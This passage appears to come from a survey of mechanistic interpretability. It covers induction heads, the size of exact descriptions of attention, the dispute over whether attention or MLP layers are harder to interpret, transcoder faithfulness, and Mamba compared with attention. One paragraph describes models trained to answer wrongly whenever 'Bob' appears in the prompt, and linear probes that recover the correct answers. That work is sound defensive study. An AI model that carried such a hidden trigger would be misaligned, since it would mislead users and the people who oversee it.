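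Composition through queries or keys changes where the later head attends, an effect that no single additional head can reproduce. With 12 heads in the first layer, the query and key sides of the score are each a sum of 13 terms, one for the token itself and one for each head. Multiplying the two sums gives 169 terms for one score in the second layer.

In small two-layer models without MLP layers, composition served mainly to build what Elhage and colleagues named induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared before. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name comes up again and the model reaches "urs", an induction head predicts "ley".

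1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one position back everywhere. At the first "ley", it adds a record that the token before it was "urs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from the changed stream. The key at the first "ley" therefore carries that record.
3. At the second "urs", the head's query matches keys that carry a record of "urs", so it attends to the first "ley".
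4. The head's OV circuit copies "ley", which raises its logit.

The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens are involved. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this with repeated sequences of random tokens, which the heads continued correctly. They also checked the weights. If the account is right, the OV circuit must copy tokens, and the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head must match identical tokens, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. They found this in every induction head.

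A single layer can't follow these steps because its keys contain no information about the previous token. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer model can do the task only if the product of its number of heads, vector length and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer model can do it with a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length, and precision that grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. *Attention with Markov*, a study of sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, found in training experiments that models with two or more layers consistently formed induction heads, while one-layer models did not.

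### Later evidence on induction heads

Induction heads became the best-known success of the fixed-weight approach. Researchers have since tested whether they explain how language models learn from their prompts, and whether the heads work by the four steps above.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by comparing a model's errors at the 50th and 500th tokens. They studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, most in-context learning appeared suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads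 removed almost all in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the design so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning too, as the four-step account predicts. For large models with MLP layers, however, the evidence was only correlational. The weights of these models were also much harder to analyse, so the researchers identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. This test can find induction heads in any model, but it can't establish how a head behaves on all inputs because it uses only sample sequences.

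Later work confirmed that the heads are common but cast doubt on how much they explain. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and found a head in each with an induction score of at least 0.87, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the top induction head clearly reduced copying in three models but had little or no clear effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did comparable or greater damage.

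In-context learning can also mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as a list of countries with their capitals. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, accuracy on such tasks depended mainly on the function vector heads. In the models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the strongest function vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues to the earlier work's measure, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens, which is a poor guide to accuracy on tasks. They also observed that many function vector heads behave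 like induction heads early in training, which may mean that induction helps the function vector mechanism develop.

A training experiment suggests that strong induction isn't required for tasks beyond copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a billion-parameter model but gave it no training signal at positions where an induction head could have found the answer, about 32% of all tokens. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. On 34 tasks that call for answers beyond copying, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the correct answer, it outperformed the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%.

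The number of induction heads also depends on what else a model contains. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters have 13 to 15 of them, while models with a separate component for copying have four and copy more accurately.

The four-step account of the mechanism is incomplete even in the simplest models that have induction heads. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested it in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The experiment replaced the information on every path that the account treats as irrelevant with information from an unrelated text. Only 35% of the induction heads' contribution to the model's predictions survived, whereas a complete account would have preserved all of it. Tested alone, the claim about values preserved 90%, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries 51%.

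More detailed accounts retained 86% to 91%. They allowed the heads to match on the last three tokens instead of one, and they included first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token. Elhage and colleagues had said that induction heads could use such longer matches. They later corrected their analysis of composition because a software bug had hidden that two of the induction heads in their example also relied on a head that looks several tokens back. The added detail makes the description more accurate but longer.

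A much shorter description is possible if the task is simple enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) analysed a minimal setting in which 19 quantities describe the model's state throughout training. Only three grow large, and together they form an induction head. Training just those three gave nearly the same result.

### How long the exact description is

The smallest version of GPT-2 shows how far the fixed matrices are from a short summary. Its vectors have 768 numbers and its heads work in 64 dimensions, so a head's query and key matrices together contain 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 numbers. Some of these are redundant. One can transform the queries with any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and cancel the change with an opposite one on the keys, without affecting a single score. That removes 64² = 4,096 numbers and leaves

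64 × (2 × 768 − 64) = 94,208

free numbers in W_QK, ignoring biases, which are constants added to the queries and keys. The same count applies to W_OV, so a head has 188,416 free numbers and all 144 heads have about 27.1 million. These numbers generate the attention patterns for every possible text, given the vectors that reach each head, whereas a single text of full length already produces 75.6 million attention weights. Zhang is therefore wrong if he means that the patterns have no finite description that stays fixed across texts.

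But analytic traceability requires a description much shorter than the weights, and merging the matrices reduces the number of free parameters by only about 4%. Approximation doesn't help much either. Lee found that capturing 90% of the variation in a typical QK matrix takes 49 of the 64 directions, which still leaves about 72,900 free parameters.

Path expansion becomes unwieldy for a different reason, the number of terms. With the attention patterns frozen, multiplying out GPT-2's 12 layers gives 13¹² terms, one for each route that a reader of attention maps would face. Only 144 of these routes pass through exactly one head and 9,504 through exactly two, while about three quarters pass through 11 or 12.

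Elhage and colleagues found a way to check whether the combined effect of the long paths is small without listing them. They record a model's attention patterns, then run it repeatedly with those patterns fixed, each time allowing paths through one more head. In a two-layer model, the paths through two heads contributed little, but the researchers expected such paths to matter more in larger models. The method measures an average over sample texts, so it does not bound the error on other inputs.

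It also leaves out how the attention patterns arise. In GPT-2's last layer, the query and the key each come from a residual stream with 13¹¹ terms, even with every earlier pattern frozen and the MLP layers ignored. A single attention score is then a sum of 13²² products, or about 3 × 10²⁴. Researchers have since tried to explain scores with a small number of features.

Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer attention-only model to understanding a very large linear regression or a database. No part of the algorithm remains mysterious, but the tables contain far too much for anyone to keep in mind. The researchers claim much less about full-sized transformers. MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they had made little progress in understanding these layers. Since many heads also exchange information with MLP layers, they concluded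 that attention-only analysis can account for less than the remaining third.

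## The dispute over whether attention or the MLP layers are harder

In 2021, attention seemed easier to interpret than MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic left MLP layers out of the models they studied because they had had much less success understanding them. Less than five years later, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described MLP layers as simpler to study than attention. The older view still has supporters. In September, Ladner and Althoff (2026) wrote in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that one can usually interpret an attention layer directly, while MLP layers are hard because their neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers developed transcoders, which are interpretable substitutes for MLP layers. Attention still lacks an equivalent.

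### Why MLP layers came second in 2021

Elhage and colleagues struggled to work out what most MLP neurons did. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. The researchers had good reasons to expect more neurons to be interpretable. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which should make training more likely to give each neuron its own feature. The residual stream, by contrast, has no preferred axes, since rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change what the model does. An MLP layer also has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and information can bypass the neurons, so there should be less pressure to pack several features into one neuron.

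"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" already contained the mathematics for analyzing an interpretable neuron. In a one-layer model with MLP input matrix W_I, the product W_I W_E gives how strongly each token excites each neuron directly, and W_I W_OV W_E gives how strongly the token does so through a head that attends to it. Another product gives each neuron's effect on the logits. In a deeper model, researchers must also trace how each MLP layer affects the next, through an enormous number of neurons whose meaning nobody knows. In a note added to the paper in 2023, Chris Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers its biggest weakness.

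### What transcoders changed

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers readable features before and after an MLP layer, but no general account of how the layer computes the later features from the earlier ones. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text might show that this feature activates a particular feature after the layer. On a different text, English surnames might activate the same later feature, or the Polish surname feature might not activate it. The connection between the features passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its strength depends on the text.

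A transcoder replaces those neurons with features that each have one encoder vector e and one decoder vector d. A feature's activation is ReLU(e · x + b), where x is the layer's input and b is a constant, and the feature adds its activation times d to the output. Leaving normalisation aside, a feature in one layer contributes the following amount to a feature in a later layer at the same position:

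activation of the earlier feature × (d of the earlier feature · e of the later feature).

Suppose d is (2, 0, 1) and e is (1, 3, 0), so their dot product is 2. An activation of 0.5 contributes 1 to the later feature, and an activation of 3 contributes 6. Only the activation changes with the text, because the factor of 2 is calculated from the transcoders' weights.

The same calculation links tokens to features. For one GPT-2 feature, the tokens with the highest dot products included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. Dunefsky and colleagues also inspected 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features from a model with 410 million parameters, without knowing which were which. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, so the explicit links did not make the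 features harder to interpret.

In these calculations, when a path ran through an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied by the head's attention weight on that text without explaining the weight. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied a similar method to larger models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to all later layers. They then traced how features led to an output while holding the attention patterns fixed.

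One of Ameisen and colleagues' test prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally" again, but not why any attention head attended to it. The 2021 account of induction heads explains this, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that one might see their result as a kind of regression. They found many other cases in which leaving out why heads attend where they do made their graphs essentially useless, so the main gap in the explanation had moved from the MLP layers to attention.

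### Rank-1 features and high-rank heads

Luger and colleagues give two reasons why MLP layers are simpler to study. First, an MLP layer consists of neurons, so a researcher can build a transcoder with the same structure and hope that it computes its output the way the layer does. Second, each transcoder feature is a rank-1 object that reads one direction and writes one direction, so explaining it means finding out what those two directions represent.

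A head's attention score is a bilinear form, meaning that it depends on two vectors and is linear in each of them separately. In GPT-2, W_QK has rank up to 64, so the score between positions i and j is a sum of as many as 64 products:

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_r (a_r · x_i)(b_r · x_j).

The vectors a_r and b_r are up to 128 directions, and the OV circuit adds up to 64 more pairs.

Such a head can't be fully broken into 64 rank-1 heads. The split works for the OV circuit, because the head's output is exactly the sum of 64 parts that share one attention pattern. It fails for the attention scores, because their rank-1 terms are summed before the softmax. For example, the score of a head that looks for French cities might have two rank-1 terms, one that adds 2 for anything French and one that adds 2 for any city.

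| Earlier token | Score | Weight in the full head | Weight in a "French" head | Weight in a "city" head | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 + 2 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Camembert | 2 + 0 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Tokyo | 0 + 2 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The full head concentrates on "Paris". The two smaller heads together give "Paris" less than half of their attention, and raising their scores would never bring that share above half. A better-chosen set of rank-1 heads might come closer, but Luger and colleagues suspect that no such set can approximate every real head well. They leave open whether most attention tasks need only rank 2 to 6, which they consider manageable, or whether some need nearly the full rank.

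However, a high-rank matrix needs a long description only when no simple rule relates its output directions. A head that copies any earlier word has to write a different direction for each word, so its OV circuit has high rank, but one sentence can state the rule. The identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, has the highest possible rank and is also easy to describe.

Luger and colleagues also compare one learned feature with a whole head, which makes the MLP layer look smaller than it is. For each GPT-2 layer, Ladner and Althoff tested a transcoder with 24,576 features, eight times the number of neurons in the layer. The transcoder's encoder and decoder vectors contain about 37.7 million numbers, while the layer's matrices contain 4.7 million. Transcoders are useful because only a few features are active at a time, but they do not provide the short description that analytic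 traceability requires.

The rank-1 picture also fits older models better than newer ones such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama, which use gated neurons that multiply readings taken along two input directions. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), a strongly active gated neuron behaves roughly as if it had a single input direction, if one treats its positive and negative activations as separate features.

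### Two jobs in one head or one neuron

Luger and colleagues use rank to show that an attention head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition.

Suppose a head links the pieces of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". The vector for "1" is (1, 0) and the vector for "interpret" is (0, 1). The head always attends fully to the earlier piece, and its OV circuit copies that piece's vector unchanged, so it writes (1, 0) for the year and (0, 1) for the word. A later component that takes the dot product with (1, 0) gets 1 for the year and 0 for the word, so the head's output alone is enough to distinguish the two jobs.

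If one neuron does both jobs, it reads the direction (1, 1) to respond to both inputs, which gives an activation of 1 in each case. It can write only one direction, say (2, 1), so it writes the same vector for the year and for the word. Making the neuron respond twice as strongly to words wouldn't solve the problem, because a strong year signal would then produce the same output as a weak word signal.

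A second neuron can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose neuron A responds to years and words, while neuron B responds to years and surnames.

| Input | A | B | ReLU(A + B − 1) | ReLU(A − B) | ReLU(B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Word | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Surname | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Later neurons can recover all three features, but only by combining neurons A and B. Storing three features in two neurons like this is called superposition, so a researcher has to study both neurons together to find any one of the features.

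Researchers have an additional case to handle because a polysemantic head may or may not share its jobs with other heads. Luger and colleagues haven't determined which is true of the polysemantic head they found in Claude Haiku 3.5. But a head that doesn't share its jobs may be easier to untangle than a polysemantic neuron, because its own output already separates those jobs.

### What a transcoder for attention would need

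Luger and colleagues want to replace an attention layer with "attentional features", units that each do one job, are rarely active and together reproduce the layer. They expect each unit to resemble an attention head, perhaps with a different size or nonlinear function. They name four obstacles to finding such units.

1. Nobody knows what attentional features look like. Finding out requires more studies of individual heads, especially heads that attend over long distances. Researchers also need to learn how often heads use the softmax to set priorities, for example by attending to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind if it is not. Luger and colleagues have examined one pair of positions at a time, which hides such competition.
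2. One head may do several unrelated jobs. A solution would find weights for several new heads, one for each job, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output. The eventual goal is a procedure that does this automatically for any head.
3. One job may be spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model, although *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that about a quarter of its learned attention units are spread in this way. They want one clear example first, then a toy model that reproduces it, and finally an automatic method for undoing it.
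4. A single job may need a high-rank unit. Progress would mean choosing a head that seems to do one job by itself and describing what it computes in a way that holds across a broad range of text.

Splitting a head is harder than splitting a vector because attention weights must add up to one. In the example above, a new head that handles years would still have to attend to something when the text contains only the word "interpretability". It would add nothing to the output only if it attended to a position whose value is zero.

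Several of these obstacles also exist in MLP layers, where individual neurons do several unrelated jobs and features are spread across neurons. Researchers built transcoders to address this problem. The need for high-rank units is more specific to attention and is the main reason to doubt that the same solution will work there.

### How faithful the replacements are

The case for MLP layers depends on transcoders computing their outputs the same way as the layers they replace. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption and that it is sometimes false.

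In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each input number, using one ReLU neuron for positive values and one for negative values. When trained on random inputs, the transcoder learned nearly the same neurons. When one input, with 1s in its first three places and zeros elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature just for that input, because one active feature is sparser than three. Anyone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the original layer had memorised the input. In this example, the problem largely disappeared when Olah also trained the transcoder to match how the layer's output changes with small changes in its input.

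Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model by hiding the intermediate steps of its computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical model that computes its output in several steps. The transcoder can reproduce the model's behaviour with a sum of one-step shortcuts instead.

Errors also appear in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence. In another test, they corrected the replacement's errors on a given text, then disturbed both models in the same way. One layer later, the effects were still similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later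 layers.

Ladner and Althoff tested whether the same transcoder features stay active when the wording of a sentence changes. They picked ambiguous words in Wikipedia sentences and changed the text before them, either by replacing one word with a synonym or by having a language model rephrase the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. An index of 1 means the lists are identical, while 0.2 means about 7 of the 20 features remain.

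| Model | One synonym, average over layers | One synonym, worst layer | Rephrased, average over layers | Rephrased, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Ladner and Althoff highlight larger drops of 73% and 95%, but those come from a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2's residual stream, so they aren't evidence about explanations of MLP layers.

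Even the transcoder figures describe a worst case. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff drew a box around the internal vectors that its paraphrases produced, then searched the box for the point that changed the active features most. That point might not come from any actual sentence. The model may also respond differently to a paraphrase, and a faithful replacement should then change too. Substituting a single synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases.

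They compared each GPT-2 layer with its transcoder at the same point, which avoids this second problem because both receive the same input. They found substantial differences in every layer, and these tended to grow with depth. This is stronger evidence that transcoders are unfaithful, although the search could again find points that no text produces.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that the original neurons are more useful than researchers had assumed. In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features closely matched single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these features made up 6% to 37% of the transcoder, depending on the model's size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. The other features varied more from one training run to another and matched the layer's response to small changes less closely.

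Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement for the layer from its original neurons, keeping only the most active ones and correcting their combined output with a trained matrix. With this replacement, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders, even though the layer's output was reproduced less accurately. But neurons remain polysemantic over their full range of activations and rarely represent very specific concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature chosen for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase in about 76% of cases, while the chosen neuron almost never did.

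### What each side can claim

Ladner and Althoff are right that attention patterns are readable without a trained replacement. The rows and columns of a pattern are positions in a text, whereas the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 layer have no labels. But a pattern shows only where one head attends on one text. Luger and colleagues want to know what a head does on all texts, so the two groups rank the same layers by different standards. Elhage and colleagues based their ranking on the fixed matrices, which apply to all texts, and their 2021 algebra is still valid.

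Luger and colleagues can claim that MLP layers have the better tools today, partly because of the operation itself. A neuron in an older MLP layer writes one direction, and the layer's output is a plain sum over its neurons. An attention head works with many directions, and its softmax prevents researchers from splitting the scores in the same way. But Luger and colleagues have not shown that attention will stay harder. Elhage and colleagues made little progress on MLP layers while they looked for meaning in single neurons, and MLP layers seemed harder than attention until researchers found better units to study. Researchers may still find better units for attention too.

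Transcoders haven't made MLP layers analytically traceable either, because a transcoder is larger than the layer it replaces and can differ from it substantially. A fair comparison of attention and the MLP layers would allow the same error for both and measure how long a description each needs, which none of these studies does.

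## The case that any content-dependent mixing is equally hard

Comparing attention with MLP layers can't show whether the difficulty comes from attention itself or from mixing positions in general, because MLP layers never move information between positions. State-space models are a closer comparison because they also mix positions, but without comparing pairs of tokens. The simplest of them have an exact and very short summary. According to the fourth view, a model with or without attention has no such summary once its mixing becomes content-dependent, meaning that the weights for combining positions depend on the input.

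### A sequence layer with an exact summary

A state-space layer carries a list of N numbers, called its state, from one position to the next. Each coordinate of the token vectors, or channel, has its own state. If x_t is a channel's input at position t, h_t its state and y_t its output, then

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t and y_t = C h_t.

The matrix A sets how much of the old state is kept, B sets how the input enters the state, and C sets how the layer computes its output from the state. The layer is linear time-invariant if A, B and C are the same at every position.

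Suppose the state is a single number, A = 0.5, and B and C are both 1. For the inputs 4, 0 and 2, the state is first 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 0 = 2, then 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3. Each input's contribution halves at every step, so the last output is 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 3. The weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on form the layer's kernel. In general, the kernel is CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. The weight on an earlier token depends only on how far back it is, not on what the tokens are.

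The transfer function, here 1/(1 − 0.5z⁻¹), contains the same information in another form. Setting z to 1 shows that the layer eventually doubles a constant input, and setting z to −1 shows that it shrinks a sign-alternating input to two thirds of its size. Stacking two such layers multiplies their transfer functions, so a purely linear stack collapses into one layer, as a stack of matrices does.

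This layer is analytically traceable in the full sense. Its kernel weights after the first ten add up to 1/512, so dropping them causes an error of at most 0.002 for inputs between −1 and 1, however long the text is. Layers with larger states are still easy to describe. If A is diagonal and the state has 16 numbers, 32 numbers determine a channel's exact kernel, and therefore all 524,800 weights that connect the positions of a 1,024-token text. Real networks put nonlinear steps between such layers, so this kind of summary covers only the mixing and not the whole network.

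### Letting the matrices depend on the input

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues describe a halfway case in *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing*, where the decay A stays fixed while B and C vary with the input. The weight that position i puts on an earlier position j is then the product of a number for i, a number for j, and a fixed kernel weight for the distance between them. Most of the short description still applies, because only two numbers per token differ from one text to another.

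Mamba, a family of language models from 2023, makes the decay depend on the input too. At each token, fixed matrices compute B_t, C_t and a positive step size Δ_t, and the decay is A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where A is negative. A large step wipes out most of the old state and lets the new token in. A small step preserves the state and nearly ignores the token. Models of this kind are called selective. Writing out the first three states, with B_t now including the step size, gives

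- h_1 = B_1 x_1
- h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2
- h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

Multiplying h_3 by C_3 turns the output into a weighted sum of the three inputs. In general, position i puts the following weight on position j:

M_ij = C_i A_i A_{i−1} … A_{j+1} B_j.

Suppose B and C are still 1, but the decay is now 0.9 at ordinary words and 0.1 at full stops.

| Layer and text | Weight of third token on first | On second | On itself |
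|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decay of 0.5, any text | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Selective, "rain fell today" | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Selective, "rain . today" | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 |

The two selective rows have different weights at the same distance, so the layer no longer has a kernel. Each channel has a different table of weights for every text. An attention weight also depends on the other tokens in the text, because the weights in each row add up to a fixed total. In Mamba, the full stop lowers the weight on "rain" because it lies between the other two tokens.

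*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* counts these tables. A small image-recognition version of Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three heads, so Mamba produces 128 times as many tables, each a sum of N simpler tables, one for each number in the state. If the number of weights made attention opaque, as the tensor-lifting argument holds, Mamba would be far more opaque. But the count overstates the complexity here too, because all the channels in a layer share the same B_t and C_t and differ only in their decay rates and step sizes.

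The reply from fixed weights also applies here. Multiplying the decays adds their exponents, so A_i … A_{j+1} equals exp(A(Δ_i + … + Δ_{j+1})). A mixing weight therefore depends on the earlier token, the later token and the sum of the step sizes since the earlier token. Fixed matrices compute all of these from the layer's inputs. With a selective decay, the layer no longer has a short kernel, but it still has an exact description about as long as its fixed weights. Elhage and colleagues give the same kind of description for an attention head.

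### The formal link with attention

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, showed that some state-space models and some forms of attention are the same function. Suppose that each A_t multiplies the whole state by a single number a_t. These numbers can then move to the front of the formula:

M_ij = (a_i … a_{j+1}) × (C_i · B_j).

The second factor is a dot product between a vector computed from the later token and a vector computed from the earlier one, so C acts as the query, B as the key, and the input x_j as the value. The layer is therefore a form of attention without softmax, in which the intervening tokens scale down each score. Updating a state token by token gives the same outputs as filling in the whole table. Dao and Gu used this equivalence to design Mamba-2, a faster successor to Mamba.

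The original Mamba lets each number in the state decay at its own rate, so the match is looser. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) describes it as linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, with some changes. Mamba adds a gate on the input, a gate that discards old information, and a shortcut around the state, and it omits the normalisation of the weights and the separate heads. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the attention view to other gated recurrent networks.

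Mamba still isn't equivalent to GPT-2's softmax attention. Dao and Gu note that their results cover only "certain flavors of attention", which don't include softmax attention. Mamba's weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one, so an entry in its table isn't a share of a total. The link therefore gives the fourth view only limited support. It shows that a model can have content-dependent pairwise weights without using softmax or computing a table, but not that the two kinds of table are equally hard to summarise.

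*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* also tested whether Mamba's tables work as explanations. It applied attention rollout, which multiplies the tables from layer to layer, to a Mamba image classifier and a transformer of similar size, then blanked out each image's pixels in order of estimated importance. If the ranking is good, accuracy should drop quickly when the most important pixels go first, and it averaged 18.8% for Mamba and 20.6% for the transformer. Accuracy should stay high when the least important go first, and it averaged 41.9% and 43.5%. Mamba's accuracy was lower in both tests, which may only mean that blank patches disrupt it more. According to the paper, such scores can be used to compare explanations of one model, but not to rank models by how explainable they are.

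### Lenses, steering and probes

Researchers were studying recurrent networks long before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues trace this work to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman plotted how a small network's state moved as it read a sentence. In 2015, other researchers found individual neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. After Mamba, the new question was whether methods designed for transformers would work on a recurrent model of similar ability.

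Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three such methods on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model. They mainly compared Mamba with a transformer, both with about three billion parameters and trained on the same text.

The first method, steering, adds a vector to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. Researchers compute the vector by averaging the difference between examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't. Across seven behaviours, steering changed a behaviour's probability by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in the transformer. Paulo and colleagues also added vectors to the recurrent state, which has no direct counterpart in a transformer. This worked too, but combining the two kinds of steering had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

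The tuned lens trains a linear translation for each layer that turns that layer's residual stream into a prediction of the next token. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth and were better than those from an untrained translation.

The last experiment used models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Paulo and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal vectors, on easy questions without "Bob". They then tested whether the probes could recover the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best probe scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer. A detector for the unusual "Bob" cases scored 0.82 in Mamba and 0.85 in the transformer.

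Paulo and colleagues conclude that these tools largely work without modification. But all three read or change the residual stream, which Mamba and transformers share. They would work just as well even if one kind of mixing were much harder to explain than the other, so their success is little evidence for or against the fourth view. Methods that trace how information moves between positions are a better test.

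### Tracing a circuit in Mamba

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters completes short passages about three friends. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the passage breaks off after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The answer is "Lucas", the name that appears only once. The model gets about 96% of such passages right.

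In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, but in a Mamba layer it moves through both the state and a short convolution before it, which mixes each token with the few tokens preceding it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore had to block both routes at once, which they did by replacing the input to a layer's convolution, at every position, with values from a sentence that had a different answer. Starting with all layers blocked, they repeatedly unblocked the layer that helped most until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of layers they found, while layer 0 was in only 18% of them.

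Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then looked inside layer 39. Its convolution moves information about each name one position forward, so the name enters the state at the following token. For each name, they averaged the vectors entering the state there. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's switched the model to the new name more than 95% of the time. The vectors were interchangeable among the first three name positions but much less so with the repeated names in the second sentence, so an earlier layer must have marked the repetition. They don't know why the shift occurs or what the other layers contribute.

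Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found the same shift using a different method. They trained sparse autoencoders on a Mamba model and a transformer, and most features were similar in both. Mamba's induction circuits also had the same structure as a transformer's, except that Mamba writes a token's information into the state at the next position.

The short convolution helps explain this similarity. Within a single layer, it can supply the information about the previous token that a transformer's induction heads get from an earlier layer. The modified keys in Olsson and colleagues' one-layer transformers did much the same. Poli and colleagues report that attention-free models without short convolutions do worse on every task that requires in-context learning.

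### Locating and editing facts

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer, using 2.8-billion-parameter versions of both. To locate facts, they ran a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", then ran it again with "Pelé" as the subject. During the second run, they restored one internal vector from the first and measured how far the probability of "basketball" recovered. Across 400 facts, restoring a vector had the most effect at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers and at the prompt's last token in the late layers. Transformers show the same pattern, but their MLP layers matter mainly at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, and Mamba has no component that specialises in that location.

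That difference affected fact editing. The standard method makes a rank-1 change to an MLP matrix, for example to make the model output England instead of France as the country Emmanuel Macron leads. Mamba has no MLP layers, so Sharma and colleagues tested edits to three other matrices in every layer, using 2,000 facts. Edits to each of the three succeeded in a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the matrix that produces a layer's final output worked best.

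They also used a single linear function, estimated from five examples, to approximate how each model retrieves a given kind of fact. The function reproduced more than half the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia.

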